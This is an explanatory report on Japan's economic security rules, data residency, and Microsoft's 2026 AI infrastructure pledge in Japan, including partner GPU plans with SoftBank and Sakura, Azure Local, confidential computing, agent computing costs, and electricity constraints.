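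By 2026 AI had made the problem more urgent. Committees in both houses of parliament asked the government to strengthen each infrastructure sector's protection against cyberattacks by advanced AI, citing Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as an example. Kimi Onoda, the minister for economic security, replied that the Cabinet Office would use information about software weaknesses from the national cybersecurity office when it screened equipment. The Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the debates, *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について* (2026), records both statements.

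The government added more measures after the revision passed. On 31 July it adopted a basic policy to help public bodies and infrastructure operators detect threats early, according to a Jiji report in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan adopts cybersecurity policy for early threat detection* (2026). In November it adopted an emergency cybersecurity package in response to data breaches, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches* (2026).

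The panel was also concerned that someone abroad could use medical, financial, genetic or location records to pressure people who influence national decisions or know about sensitive technology. The government planned to discuss how to stop unauthorized transfers of such data to China at the November 2025 meeting. It also linked the need for better data security to the wider use of cloud services, according to MLex's *Japan considers amending Economic Security Promotion Act as geopolitical risks rise* (2025).

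Natural disasters fit the act less well, because it concerns harm from outside Japan. They are still a good reason to care about where data centers are and how they get their power. When an earthquake blacked out all of Hokkaido in 2018, Sakura's data center at Ishikari kept running on its own power supply. A foreign company can install backup power just as well as a Japanese one can.

### What the 2026 revision left out

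Parliament passed the revised act on 10 June 2026, two months after Microsoft's pledge. Besides the change for indispensable services, the revision extends the infrastructure screening to parts of the medical sector. The health ministry expects to start with at least one hospital in each region and to reach at least one in every prefecture about three years later. The revision also creates a research institute and a council where government and companies can share confidential information.

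The Japanese government also supports business projects abroad. In *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz Projects Abroad* (2026), Jiji reported that the government would take on some of the risk of losses through the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state lender. In February, Jiji had given data centers for AI development as an example of what Japan might support overseas. So the government thinks computing outside Japan can also serve the country's security.

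The revision did not include new rules for data centers or cloud companies, although the panel had devoted a chapter to them. The panel thought the government should consider measures to keep the data held by these operators from being leaked or lost, including through weaknesses in their supply chains. It also wanted a way to learn from operators where data centers in Japan are, which suggests that the government did not know where all of them were.

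Part of the concern is how concentrated Japan's cloud market is. According to Cabinet Secretariat slides for a December 2025 meeting, the market was worth about ¥1.75 trillion in 2024, and five companies held well over half of it. The slides identify the companies only by letter, so they don't show how much of the market foreign companies hold.

In its outline of 16 January, *経済安全保障推進法改正に関する提言骨子*, the panel warned against restricting business more than necessary. It was more cautious in the final version two weeks later, adding that rules for data centers should not unduly hinder their construction, in which companies were now investing, and that the government should keep studying the matter carefully. Onoda gave parliament much the same answer in April.

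That caution applies to Microsoft's $10 billion pledge. Takaichi's government wanted both more data centers and more control over them, and in early 2026 it prioritized building them. Microsoft announced the pledge while the rules for companies like it were still undecided, and it has an obvious interest in those rules.

The lower house added a clause requiring the government to examine "promptly" what more it should do to keep economic activity from endangering national security, and to act on the results. Onoda named data security among the changing conditions that made a quick review necessary, although the clause itself does not mention data.

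### Must data stay in Japan?

None of the four parts of the Economic Security Promotion Act contains a general requirement that companies store or process their data in Japan. The part on critical supplies encourages domestic processing by paying for some of the machines. The part on essential services lets ministries object to a supplier or contractor, but they judge the risk of sabotage, not simply where the equipment is. A bank could in principle fail the review even if its equipment is in Tokyo, or pass with equipment abroad.

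The main privacy law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, generally requires a company to get a person's consent before giving their data to a third party. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the April 2026 bill to amend it proposed new exceptions to that rule and new duties for companies that process data for others. Parliament passed the amendments on 10 July, introducing administrative fines. PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains that the law also applies to foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan while selling them goods or services. The law therefore regulates what companies do with personal data wherever they are, and keeping the data in Japan is not enough to comply.

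A security assessment program called ISMAP and a 2018 agreement between ministries on procurement apply to computer systems that the government buys. Separate laws protect official secrets. The government is also studying how its agencies should use cloud services for highly confidential information. Public bodies can go further than the general law because, as customers, they can require domestic storage in their contracts.

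The gearbox manufacturer from earlier is therefore fairly free to choose where its design files are stored and processed. Export controls may apply if it sends sensitive technical information abroad, and unfair competition law protects its trade secrets against theft, but neither generally requires it to keep ordinary design files in Japan. If it wants an AI model to examine its drawings on Japanese GPUs, the reason is more likely to be its own caution or a customer's demand than a legal duty.

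Japan may tighten its rules on personal data. On 5 October 2026 the Thai news site RYT9 carried a Kyodo report that the government plans another revision of the act for the 2027 session of parliament. Several hundred organizations, including banks and hospitals, that hold large amounts of sensitive personal data would have to notify the government before passing it to a third party. The data would include medical histories, locations, fingerprints, genetic information and financial transactions.

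The plan also applies to organizations that put such data in an outside cloud or data center. The government is considering a system for deciding whether to allow a transfer, which could let it keep some data away from a provider it distrusted. Each decision would apply to particular data and a particular recipient, so the system would not be a blanket rule on location. Experts were to start discussing the details, including penalties and the rules for cloud and data-center operators, later in October.

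Japan has a diplomatic reason for avoiding a blanket rule. It has promoted "Data Free Flow with Trust", the principle that data should move freely between countries that protect it properly. It would be awkward for Japan to argue for this abroad while restricting data flows at home. The panel reminded the government of its support for the principle and wanted new rules to be consistent with Japan's international commitments.

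### Security or industrial protection?

Companies in almost any industry can call their work essential, and a government that wants to help domestic companies will find "security" a more respectable reason than "protection". Critics can point to Sakura. The state expects to pay half of the company's investment, gave it extra time to qualify for the Government Cloud, and then chose it for a test whose stated purpose was to create demand for Japanese AI. One member of the expert panel said that international competitiveness and a stronger industrial base were also important to economic security, a view that makes security policy hard to distinguish from industrial policy.

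Onoda answered a related question about economic freedom in parliament on 2 June 2026. She said Article 5 of the act means that individuals and companies should in principle be free to do business and that the government should regulate no more than necessary. Committees in both houses asked the government to go further when applying the revised act, by considering economic growth, respecting companies' independence and not unfairly obstructing competition between them.

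This answers complaints about regulation better than complaints about subsidies. A grant to Sakura restricts no one, so it can comply with a limit on regulation and still distort competition. The committees' wording about competition is more relevant to this problem, but it is a request about how the government should apply the law, so it has less force than a clause in the law itself.

The government's actions are a stronger defense. It kept American companies in the Government Cloud, welcomed Microsoft's $10 billion investment and has so far imposed no new rules on foreign cloud operators. If it wanted to protect Sakura from competition, it would be unlikely to praise Microsoft's expansion in Japan. Its policy looks more like an attempt to keep at least one domestic alternative in business, which is reasonable if a foreign supplier might one day become unavailable.

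The government's case for designating cloud computing as a critical supply is weakest on the requirement that there be a real prospect of someone outside Japan cutting it off. With rare earths, the obvious concern is China. But three of the most important foreign cloud suppliers are American, and the United States is Japan's ally. The government has not had to explain publicly whether it fears a decision in Washington, a Chinese attack on the connections between Japan and foreign data centers, or something else. At least one member of the panel asked the government to make clear from whom Japan was protecting its data.

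What Japan should buy depends on which threat it is guarding against. If an enemy cut the undersea cables, GPUs in Japan would help regardless of who owns them, as long as the software that manages them kept working, so Microsoft's data centers could be as useful as Sakura's. But more Azure data centers would do little to reduce the risk that an American company stops serving Japanese customers, whether by its own choice or on its government's orders.

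## How would AI processing be kept inside Japan?

A Japanese company that wants to use Microsoft's AI tools while keeping the computing in Japan has three possible routes. It can rent computing in Microsoft's Japanese cloud regions. It can install Azure Local, a version of Azure that runs on the customer's own machines. The newest route, which Microsoft announced in April 2026, would let the customer keep using Azure while its work runs on GPUs belonging to SoftBank Corp. or Sakura Internet.

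| | Microsoft's Japanese regions | Partner GPUs through Azure | Azure Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hardware | Microsoft | SoftBank or Sakura | The customer |
| Who operates it | Microsoft | SoftBank or Sakura runs the GPUs, Microsoft runs Azure | The customer |
| Where storage happens | Japan, with exceptions for some services | Japan, but nobody has said on whose machines | The customer's premises |
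| Where inference happens | Japan only if the service and its settings guarantee it | The partner's data centers in Japan | The customer's premises |
| Where management happens | Azure's control plane | Azure, under the plan with Sakura | Azure's control plane, or a local copy if disconnected |

Customers could use Microsoft's regions and Azure Local before the pledge. Takaichi singled out the partner GPUs, but in early December 2026 there was still no public sign that anyone could use them through Azure.

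### Microsoft's own regions

Files are fairly easy to keep in a Japanese region, but inference is harder to keep there because Microsoft can serve more customers by sending each request to any free GPU, which may be in another country.

For many of the models that Microsoft sells through its Foundry service, customers have to choose a type of deployment. As the service worked in early 2026, a "global" deployment kept stored data in the customer's chosen geography but let Microsoft process prompts and answers anywhere it ran the model. A regional deployment also kept the processing in the chosen region. A company that stored everything in Japan but chose a global deployment could therefore have its confidential prompts processed abroad. Choosing a regional deployment can limit which models a company can use, because Microsoft does not offer every model that way in every region.

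Microsoft made a more specific promise about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. In November 2025 it said that customers in Japan could choose to have their Copilot interactions processed in the country by the end of that year. The promise covered only normal operations, and it does not apply to searches that Copilot sends to the web. It also did not apply to models from the American company Anthropic when Microsoft widened their use in Copilot in January 2026, so the country where a question was processed could depend on which model answered it.

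In its April announcement, Microsoft mentioned a storage option for GitHub customers but did not say where GitHub's AI assistant would process their code. The announcement also contains no guarantee that inference for the other named AI products would stay in Japan. Customers who need such a guarantee have to look for it in the terms of each service.

### Azure Local

With Azure Local, the customer runs Azure software in its own building, on servers from a hardware maker that Microsoft has approved. Files and AI models stay there unless the customer sends them elsewhere. In the ordinary version, the customer manages the servers through Microsoft's cloud, and the servers must connect to it at least once every 30 days. If they miss that deadline, existing programs keep running, but the customer can't create new virtual machines.

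The disconnected version removes this link by running a copy of the control plane on the customer's own hardware, so staff can sign in, start programs and set permissions without any outside connection. Microsoft says customers can enforce the same kinds of rules as in Azure while completely cut off from the public cloud.

This route gives a customer more operational control than the other two. It is also the best protection if someone cuts the undersea cables or Microsoft suspends the customer's cloud account. Microsoft would still write the software, and a disconnected customer would have to bring in updates itself.

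The drawback is that the customer has to do most of the work of a cloud company. It must buy enough GPUs for its busiest period, though some will sit idle the rest of the time, and employ people who can run them. It is also limited to models it can install on its own machines, which rules out OpenAI's leading ones. A hospital or a defense supplier might accept these demands, but renting is probably cheaper for a manufacturer that trains a large model twice a year.

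### "Will offer" or "under study"?

Microsoft sounded more certain than Sakura Internet about offering Japanese partners' GPUs through Azure. In English, Microsoft wrote that "domestic providers will offer GPU-based AI compute services through Azure". In a joint Japanese release the same day, its Japanese subsidiary and Sakura said only that they had begun to study developing such a service together. Sakura attached that release to a notice telling investors that it had decided nothing concrete.

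These statements do not quite contradict each other, because "will offer" can express an intention, but anyone who read only the English version would think the companies had a deal. Sakura's version deserves more weight because Sakura is a listed company whose shares rose 20% that day, so it had good reason to be careful about what it told shareholders. It also promised to promptly announce anything it later had to disclose.

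Microsoft's English announcement includes both versions. A few paragraphs after "will offer", Sakura's president, Kunihiro Tanaka, says his company is "exploring the potential" to give customers in Japan more flexible options.

SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, said in the same announcement that customers would be able to "leverage SoftBank's AI computing platform from within the Microsoft Azure environment". He gave no date, price or technical description. In Sakura's case, only Microsoft has said that such a service would exist.

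The joint release probably also explains why Reuters listed government agencies among the intended customers. In it, Sakura Internet and Microsoft Japan named government and public bodies with confidential data, alongside robotics companies and developers of Japanese language models. They said all these customers need confidentiality and data sovereignty but have few suppliers to choose from in Japan.

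### How Azure could reach a partner's GPUs

Under the rough division of labor in the joint release, Sakura would supply the computing and the customer would work in Azure, with its applications, user interface, management functions and supporting services. Language models and similar assets would stay in Japan. The companies said the form of the service and its technical specifications might change.

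Several designs would fit this description. For example, Microsoft could leave Sakura's system as it is and connect it to Azure with an existing Microsoft product, Azure Arc. A small program on Sakura's machines would keep a connection to Azure open and collect instructions through it. When an engineer starts a training run in Azure, the program picks up the request, Sakura's GPUs do the work, and Azure receives progress reports. If the connection fails, the run can continue, but the engineer can't start another one through Azure.

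Alternatively, Microsoft could install its own cloud software in Sakura's data center. Engineers would find this more like ordinary Azure, but Sakura would have less control. Sakura could still cut the power, and its staff would replace broken parts, but Microsoft's software would decide which jobs ran on which GPUs.

In the simplest design, customers would order GPU time through Azure and then work on Sakura's own system. This would leave Sakura with the most control, but the design doesn't fit the release well, because the companies said customers would use Azure's management functions.

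SoftBank probably has more reason to prefer an outside connection, because it has written its own management software, Infrinia AI Cloud OS, which it announced in January (SoftBank, 2026). Infrinia uses Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts programs across many machines and restarts them when they fail. According to SoftBank, Infrinia keeps different customers' work separate, automates maintenance, and can connect to an operator's customer portal and billing system. Azure could in principle replace that portal, though SoftBank has not said that it will.

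### Following one robot model

Suppose the robot manufacturer from earlier wants a robot arm to pick up bundles of cable and put them into boxes. The bundles bend and tangle differently each time, so the manufacturer's engineers can't program every movement in advance. They need to train a model on recordings from the factory, and the recordings are confidential.

Yaskawa Electric, a Japanese robot maker, demonstrated a robot doing this job in July 2026, using SoftBank's GPU cloud. SoftBank's *AI Data Center GPU Cloud Supports the Learning Loop for Physical AI* describes the process. The robot gathered sensor data as it worked. Once there was enough data, software generated artificial variations, and the GPUs trained a model on both the real and artificial data. The model had to pass a test in simulation before it was installed on the real robot, which then gathered data for the next round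 as it worked. SoftBank's account does not mention Azure. Suppose our manufacturer wants to follow the same process on Sakura's GPUs, through Azure.

Keeping AI processing in Japan starts with the training data, which includes camera recordings that show how the factory is laid out, what it makes and how fast. Microsoft's promise that "data residency remains in Japan" presumably covers these recordings, but the companies have not said whose storage they would use. GPUs read training data repeatedly, so they work best with a copy nearby. The manufacturer would probably keep its originals in Azure and a working copy at Sakura's data center. Both copies would be in Japan, but two companies, Microsoft and Sakura, would then hold the factory's secrets instead of one. The artificial data needs the same protection because the software makes it from the real recordings.

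Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. They are the project's most valuable result, and anyone with access can copy them. The published plan is clearest on this point, because the companies wrote that language models and similar assets would stay in Japan, which presumably includes a robot model. They did not say who would be allowed to export the weights, or whether the rule also covers the backup copies saved periodically during training.

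When the robot is working, each prompt is a camera image with an instruction, and each output specifies where the robot should grip. Neither has to leave the factory if the manufacturer runs the finished model on a computer beside the robot, but if it uses Sakura's GPUs, the prompts go to Sakura and the outputs come back. The Nation reported that Azure users would be able to "complete" their processing on the partners' machines, which suggests that inference would happen there. But the application and its user interface would belong to Azure, so prompts and outputs would probably pass through Microsoft's software too. Microsoft could run that software in its Japanese regions, but it has not promised to.

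The published plans do not mention logs. Azure would record who started each training run and when, and Sakura would record how its machines behaved. These records can reveal that a manufacturer is working on something new and roughly how large the project is. Application logs can be more sensitive, because developers often set them to save whole prompts when an error occurs. A contract that requires data to stay in Japan should therefore say whether logs count as data.

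The engineers also need credentials to sign in. Azure customers normally use Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, and the joint service would probably use it too. Microsoft would then control access to Sakura's GPUs, and if it suspended the manufacturer's account, the engineers might be unable to reach the GPUs or the weights. A second set of credentials, issued by Sakura, would solve much of this problem and is one of the first things a careful customer should ask for.

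Technical support could send data out of Japan even if normal processing stays there. Suppose a manufacturer buys the service through Azure and a training run stops halfway. The manufacturer would send its support request to Microsoft, which might find that the fault is in Sakura's machines. Engineers at both companies might want log files or a copy of what was in memory when the run failed, and that copy could contain factory images. The companies have not said where the support staff would be or what data they could open.

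### Can the operator look?

Even if the manufacturer manages its own encryption keys, ordinary encryption protects a file only in storage or in transit. The GPUs have to process the decrypted file, so whoever runs them could in principle read it then. Moving the job from Microsoft's GPUs to Sakura's changes which company could read it.

Confidential computing reduces this risk. The processors encrypt or wall off their working memory so even the operator's administrators cannot read it. They also produce a signed report of the hardware and software in use, which the customer's system checks before releasing the key.

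In June 2026, Sakura and Acompany, a Japanese privacy technology company, ran inference on Nvidia H200 GPUs in one of Sakura's Japanese data centers while keeping the data hidden from the operator, according to クラウド Watch's *さくらインターネットとAcompany、ソブリンAIの実現に向け国内データセンターのGPU環境を利用したAI処理の検証に成功* (2026). The companies combined protections from Nvidia and Intel, and said nobody had verified this combination in a Japanese data center before.

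The test is good news for our manufacturer, which might not have to trust Sakura's staff with its prompts. But the companies tested only inference, not training, which for a large model usually takes many GPUs working together for weeks. They also tested Sakura's own service without Azure, so we can't tell from the result what Microsoft's software could see.

Salvator (2026), in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs*, wrote in November that the two companies were working to extend confidential computing to "bare-metal and rack-scale AI infrastructure". Bare-metal customers rent a whole physical server, without the software that would otherwise divide it among several customers. Sakura rents out GPUs this way. Rack-scale systems, which SoftBank has, join dozens of GPUs so that they work almost as one. Nvidia and Microsoft were describing work on Azure,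 so the partners' machines would not automatically benefit.

### SoftBank's and Sakura's machines

SoftBank started the newest part of its platform on 22 December 2025 with 1,224 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in 17 racks of 72. The design has room for more than 4,000 GPUs, which SoftBank expects to provide 10.6 exaflops, or 10.6 billion billion calculations a second. If performance grows in line with the number of chips, the first 17 racks provide roughly three exaflops. SoftBank cools the chips directly with liquid because each rack produces so much heat.

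In July 2025 SoftBank had installed another system with more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, which SoftBank (2025) called the largest of its type in the world. SoftBank calls both systems its "AI computing platform", and Miyakawa used the same words in April, so we can't tell from his statement which GPUs Azure customers would get, or how many. SoftBank also needs GPUs itself, because one of its companies uses them to develop the Sarashina language model.

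Sakura's capacity is harder to establish. In 2024 it planned to have about 10,000 GPUs by the end of 2027, with help from the state subsidy, but that figure doesn't show how many it has installed. Its bare-metal service includes H200 GPUs, the type it used with Acompany. These are a generation older than SoftBank's Blackwells but good enough for serious work. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that develops AI models, chose the service for a project under a government generative AI program, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*.

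Sakura is also looking for ways to build faster. On 18 November 2026, it signed a memorandum with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to study modular data centers for AI, クラウド Watch reported. Like the April agreement with Microsoft, the memorandum only commits the companies to a study, and it will not provide any GPUs soon.

Customers who do not want to manage GPUs can use Sakura's AI Engine, which runs ready-made models for them. In October 2026 Sakura said it would stop offering one Chinese model, Kimi-K2.6, and planned to add previews of two others, from DeepSeek and the developer of the GLM models (さくらのクラウド, 2026). A customer's prompts can stay with a Japanese operator even when a Chinese model processes them. This does not require sending data to China, because the operator can run a copy of the model in Japan. "Domestic AI" can therefore refer to the machines, the model or both.

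### What was available by December 2026?

SoftBank made the most visible progress, but on its own service. SoftBank (2026) announced on 25 May that it would launch "AI Data Center GPU Cloud" in October. The service combines the new GPU racks with Infrinia and lets customers train models, process data and run inference in SoftBank's Japanese data centers. SoftBank started a trial version within its group the same day. It did not mention Microsoft or Azure in the announcement, although Miyakawa had said less than two months earlier that Azure customers would be able to use the platform.

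SoftBank's GPU cloud is intended for much the same customers as the Azure service. Tomás's *SoftBank targets sovereign AI demand in Japan* cites a SoftBank spokesperson as saying that it would suit companies that face restrictions on sending data overseas. The spokesperson expected demand mainly from large companies and technology firms that need somewhere to run models they have developed, and contrasted SoftBank's tailored service with the standardized platforms of global cloud companies. Because Microsoft is one of those cloud companies, SoftBank would both supply Azure and compete with it. When GPUs are scarce, SoftBank may prefer to rent them out directly and keep the whole price.

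SoftBank did not disclose which of its data centers would host the service (Oladimeji, 2026, *SoftBank to Roll out “AI Data Center GPU Cloud” Platform in Japan*). Any site in Japan would satisfy data residency, but a customer worried about earthquakes or power cuts would want to know the location.

Yaskawa's demonstration shows that the GPU cloud could do real work by July, at least in a joint project. There is no clear public confirmation that SoftBank opened it to paying customers in October as planned. The financial results reported in Telecompaper's *SoftBank's cloud and AI revenue jumps 37%* don't settle the matter, because they cover the six months to 30 September, before the planned launch.

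SoftBank did deliver a different sovereign cloud service, based on technology from the American company Oracle. It became available in eastern Japan in April and in western Japan on 30 September, according to クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」を西日本リージョンでも提供開始* (2026). SoftBank evidently publicizes such services when they are ready, so the lack of news about Azure is slightly stronger evidence that the Azure service is not ready.

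Sakura announced its test with Acompany, its contract with Sakana AI and its memorandum with Mitsubishi Heavy during 2026, but there is no public sign that it finished a joint service with Microsoft. Eight months is a short time to connect two companies' clouds, divide responsibilities and agree on a price, and Microsoft's investment period runs through 2029, so the delay does not mean that the project has failed.

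In the meantime, our manufacturer can train its robot on Japanese GPUs under Japanese management without the joint service, by renting them directly from Sakura, as Sakana AI did. Its engineers would have to learn two systems and move data between them instead of doing everything in Azure, but the company would not need a Microsoft account to reach its own model.

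## What will the eastern and western data-center regions add, and why do AI agents matter?

Microsoft's own data centers in Japan, which will probably get most of the pledged $10 billion, form two Azure regions. Japan East is in Tokyo and Saitama, and Japan West is in Osaka, according to Microsoft's *Azure regions list*. Both opened in February 2014, twelve years before the pledge, and let customers keep both their files and a distant backup inside Japan. Microsoft's *New Azure datacenters available in Japan* (2014) gave data residency and disaster recovery as reasons for building them.

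Microsoft seems to be planning to add computing in these two places, as Shulman Advisory reported, and has not announced a third Japanese region.

### Two regions 400 kilometers apart

Microsoft divides the data centers in each region into availability zones, which have independent power, cooling and networks. According to Microsoft's *What are availability zones?*, the zones in a region are usually within 100 kilometers of each other, and a signal should make the round trip between two zones in less than about two milliseconds. At that distance, a storage service can wait for a second zone to confirm its copy before reporting a file as saved, so if one zone then loses power, another has an identical file.

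Japan West had no availability zones until April 2025, when Microsoft added them with money from its 2024 pledge, according to its survey of its Asian regions (Microsoft, 2025). A customer in Osaka could then keep running if one zone failed, without switching to Tokyo. Microsoft also planned to start adding Nvidia GPUs in Japan that month, according to *Accelerating Japan’s growth with AI* (2025), but it did not specify how many or in which region.

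A large earthquake could damage several zones at once, so a careful customer needs the second region. The price-comparison site CloudPrice, in *Japan East (Tokyo, Saitama)*, lists the two regions as about 403 kilometers apart, so an earthquake that wrecked Tokyo would probably leave Osaka's data centers working. The regions also use different power grids, which run at 50 hertz in eastern Japan and 60 in western Japan. The links between the grids are limited, so a blackout in one is unlikely to spread to the other.

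Suppose the gearbox manufacturer keeps its design files in Japan East and pays for geo-redundant storage, which copies them to the paired region. Azure saves each file near Tokyo and then copies it to Osaka. It does not wait for Osaka to confirm, because that would slow down every save. An earthquake could therefore destroy the last few changes before Azure had copied them, but the rest would survive without leaving Japan. In some other countries, Microsoft's standard pairing would send the copy abroad, from Singapore to Hong Kong, for example, or from southern Brazil to Texas.

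Copying its files to Osaka would not be enough to keep the manufacturer's service running. Microsoft warns customers that using a paired region does not by itself give them automatic recovery. It switches geo-redundant storage over to the second region only in a catastrophe, after repeated attempts to recover the first. The manufacturer has to plan how to start its own software in Osaka, and it needs GPUs there to run its AI models. Many other companies would want those GPUs at the same time. Extra chips in Osaka would therefore make Japan more resilient only if Microsoft left some idle or customers paid to reserve them.

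### How much capacity will the money buy?

By early December 2026, Microsoft had not published a site, opening date, chip count or megawatt figure for the expansion. Nothing public clearly links the April pledge to a building permit or finished data center. *Microsoft's AI buildout* (Hess, 2026) reported 88 new data centers in July, but that figure is global and does not show how many are in Japan.

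Microsoft's dollar figure does not establish how much capacity it will add. AirTrunk, an Australian developer, plans to spend about $20 billion on about 900 megawatts in Japan, according to Telecompaper's *AirTrunk plans USD 20 bln investment in new Japanese data centres*. At that rate, roughly $22 million per megawatt, Microsoft's $10 billion would buy about 450 megawatts.

The real number is probably much lower. Developers often leave their tenants to buy the servers, and if AirTrunk's figure excludes servers, Microsoft would have to pay for GPUs on top of the buildings. Some of the $10 billion is also for training and cybersecurity. But Microsoft could get more capacity for the money by renting buildings from a developer. Nobody can confidently estimate how many megawatts the pledge will fund without knowing what Microsoft plans to buy.

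These megawatts measure the power the servers can draw, which is less than a data center's total use because cooling also takes electricity. For comparison, EconoTimes' *Digital Realty's Osaka Data Center Is Scheduled to Open in 2028* reports that Digital Realty's joint venture with Mitsubishi Corporation has about 170 megawatts at eight Japanese sites. Its next site, in Osaka, will add 24 megawatts in late 2028. If Microsoft's new buildings take as long, many will open near the end of its investment period in 2029. Microsoft can probably add chips to existing buildings sooner if they have enough power and cooling.

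### Why an agent uses more computing than a chat

Nikkei was apparently the first to connect the expansion to AI agents, and the technical part of that argument is sound. In a simple chat, a language model reads the question, writes an answer and stops. An agent works in a loop. The model chooses a step, such as opening a file, and a program carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses the next step. The market researcher IDC Japan estimates in *成長を導くAIインフラ* (2026) that one agent request takes 10 to 100 model calls, compared with one for a traditional request.

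Each call also involves processing more text. The model retains nothing from the previous call, so the program usually resends the instructions, the task and the earlier results. Late in a long job, the model may process dozens of pages just to select the next file to open.

In an invented example, an engineer at the gearbox manufacturer asks a chat assistant one question, which uses 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. A colleague asks an agent to check a whole design against the company's standards. The agent makes 40 calls, averaging 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each.

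| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total tokens | Cost units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chat call | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Agent, 40 calls | 800,000 | 20,000 | 820,000 | 900,000 |
| Same agent, reusing 90% of its input | 800,000 | 20,000 | 820,000 | 252,000 |

The agent handles about 547 times as many tokens as the chat. Token counts are a poor measure of the computing resources used, because a model can read many input tokens at once but writes its output one token at a time. The last column therefore shows resource use in units of one new input token, assuming that an output token takes five times the resources of an input token. On that assumption, the agent uses 257 times the computing resources of the chat.

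Reusing processed input lowers the cost further. Most of the text an agent sends on its tenth call is the same as on its ninth, so the server can keep the results of processing that text and process only what is new. Suppose 90% of the input is repeated and reusing it costs a tenth as much as processing it again. The 80,000 new input tokens then cost 80,000 units, the 720,000 reused ones cost 72,000, and the output still costs 100,000. The total falls by 72%, but it is still 72 times the cost of the chat.

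Reusing results takes memory to store them, and the next call has to reach a machine that can access them. The server makes these results from the customer's text, so a company that wants all its processing in Japan should ask where the provider keeps them.

The comparison is also a little unfair because the agent checked a whole design, while the chat assistant answered one question. If the engineer would otherwise have asked 30 questions to do the same job, the agent's extra cost is much smaller than the table suggests.

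### Does the evidence show growing demand?

In its April announcement, Microsoft did not give the figures that would best test Smith's remark about growing demand, such as how many of its Japanese GPUs are in use or how long customers wait for more.

Microsoft gave adoption figures instead. Nearly one in five working-age people in Japan uses generative AI, compared with about one in six worldwide, and 94% of the companies in the Nikkei 225 share index use Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft produced both figures and sells Copilot. The figures are believable, but a company can count as a user even if few of its employees use Copilot, and neither figure measures how much computing people use.

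Japanese companies were also using agents a year before the pledge. In March 2025 Microsoft listed several customers, including Woven by Toyota, which used agents to help check automotive software against safety guidelines, and Daiwa Securities, which used them in its call centers. These examples show that demand exists, but they come from a promotional announcement and do not include the number of tasks the agents performed.

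Azure's sales are stronger evidence, because customers had to pay. Hess reported that they passed $100 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. That figure comes from Microsoft's own results, covers sales worldwide, and includes ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

The best evidence on Japan comes from IDC Japan, which sells research to technology companies but does not sell data-center capacity. It expects spending on inference servers to overtake spending on training servers in 2027 and to reach about 60% of the Japanese AI server market by 2030, partly because of the spread of agents. It also forecasts that hyperscalers' spending on AI infrastructure in Japan will grow by 12% a year from 2025 to 2030, or about 76% over the five years.

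That growth is far smaller than the increase in another IDC forecast. By 2027, IDC expects the world's 2,000 largest companies to use ten times as many agents, and the load of tokens and calls to rise a thousandfold. Falling computing costs explain part of the gap. IDC says the cost of a token fell to one three-hundredth in two years, as customers chose more suitable models and providers gained from scale. If the load rose a thousandfold while the cost per token fell to one three-hundredth, spending would rise only about 3.3-fold. These figures cover different places and periods, so this is not a forecast for Japan, but it does show that the number of data centers won't have to grow as fast as the number of tokens.

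Agents may also spread more slowly than IDC expects. To do useful work, they need access to a company's internal data, and in IDC's February 2026 survey only 22% of Japanese organizations were making full use of such data for AI. Another 20% were only testing it. These figures probably indicate both that there is room for growth and that companies find it difficult to use their data this way.

The case for more inference capacity in Japan is good, and agents are a sensible part of it. How much more Japan needs is far less certain, and we can't tell from any of these figures whether $10 billion is too much or too little.

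### Electricity, fuel and land

Microsoft can buy GPUs faster than Japan can build power lines. In November 2026, the Russian newspaper Vek reported in *Япония строит дата-центры у электростанций для развития ИИ* (2026) that JERA, a large Japanese electricity producer, was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Anthropic about data centers beside power plants. The talks were prompted by a growing shortage of power for AI, and a site next to a plant could need less new transmission line. The report is second-hand and describes only talks, but it suggests that Microsoft does not take its future electricity supply in Japan for granted.

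The government wants to speed up grid connections by giving data centers preferential access under certain conditions, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Japan will den Bau von Rechenzentren mit bevorzugtem Zugang zum Stromnetz beschleunigen*. The electricity industry newspaper Denki Shimbun reported the timetable on 2 December in *政府、ＤＣ誘致で電源・系統対策強化へ* (2026). Until about 2030, the government will try to get as much as possible out of existing power plants and lines. After that, it plans to develop nuclear plants, renewables and new lines together. It expects to find sites for more than 20 gigawatts of data centers in total, over 20 times AirTrunk's planned capacity.

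Those are possible sites, and a strategy due at the end of the year will come too late to provide power for a data center in 2027. For almost all of Microsoft's investment period, Japan will have to rely mainly on its existing power system.

That system burns a lot of gas and coal, and Japan imports nearly all of both. A war or blockade that stopped fuel shipments would therefore threaten AI processing in Tokyo as well as the undersea cables that connect Japan to processing abroad. A gas shortage would also raise the price of running every GPU in the country, whether it belonged to Microsoft or Sakura.

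Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of four solar projects in Japan, totaling 100 megawatts, for 20 years. Three were still under construction at the time of the report (De Chant, 2025, *Microsoft buys another 100 MW of solar, this time in Japan*). Because of night and clouds, solar panels in Japan average roughly 15% of their maximum output over a year. The deal therefore provides about 15 megawatts on average, and none at night. That average is less than Digital Realty's one new Osaka site could draw.

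Microsoft has limited choice of land because the zones in a region must be close together. In *データセンターと通信*, slides for the communications ministry, Microsoft Japan set the maximum delay between zones at 1.2 milliseconds, which it equated to about 120 kilometers. Microsoft therefore can't expand Japan East with a new zone in Hokkaido, where land is cheaper and the air is cooler. A site there would have to be a separate region or do work, such as training, that doesn't need to stay synchronized with Tokyo. Other companies are already trying Hokkaido. According to Shulman Advisory, Getworks opened a data center in shipping containers at Tomakomai with 2 megawatts of capacity and plans to expand it to 10.

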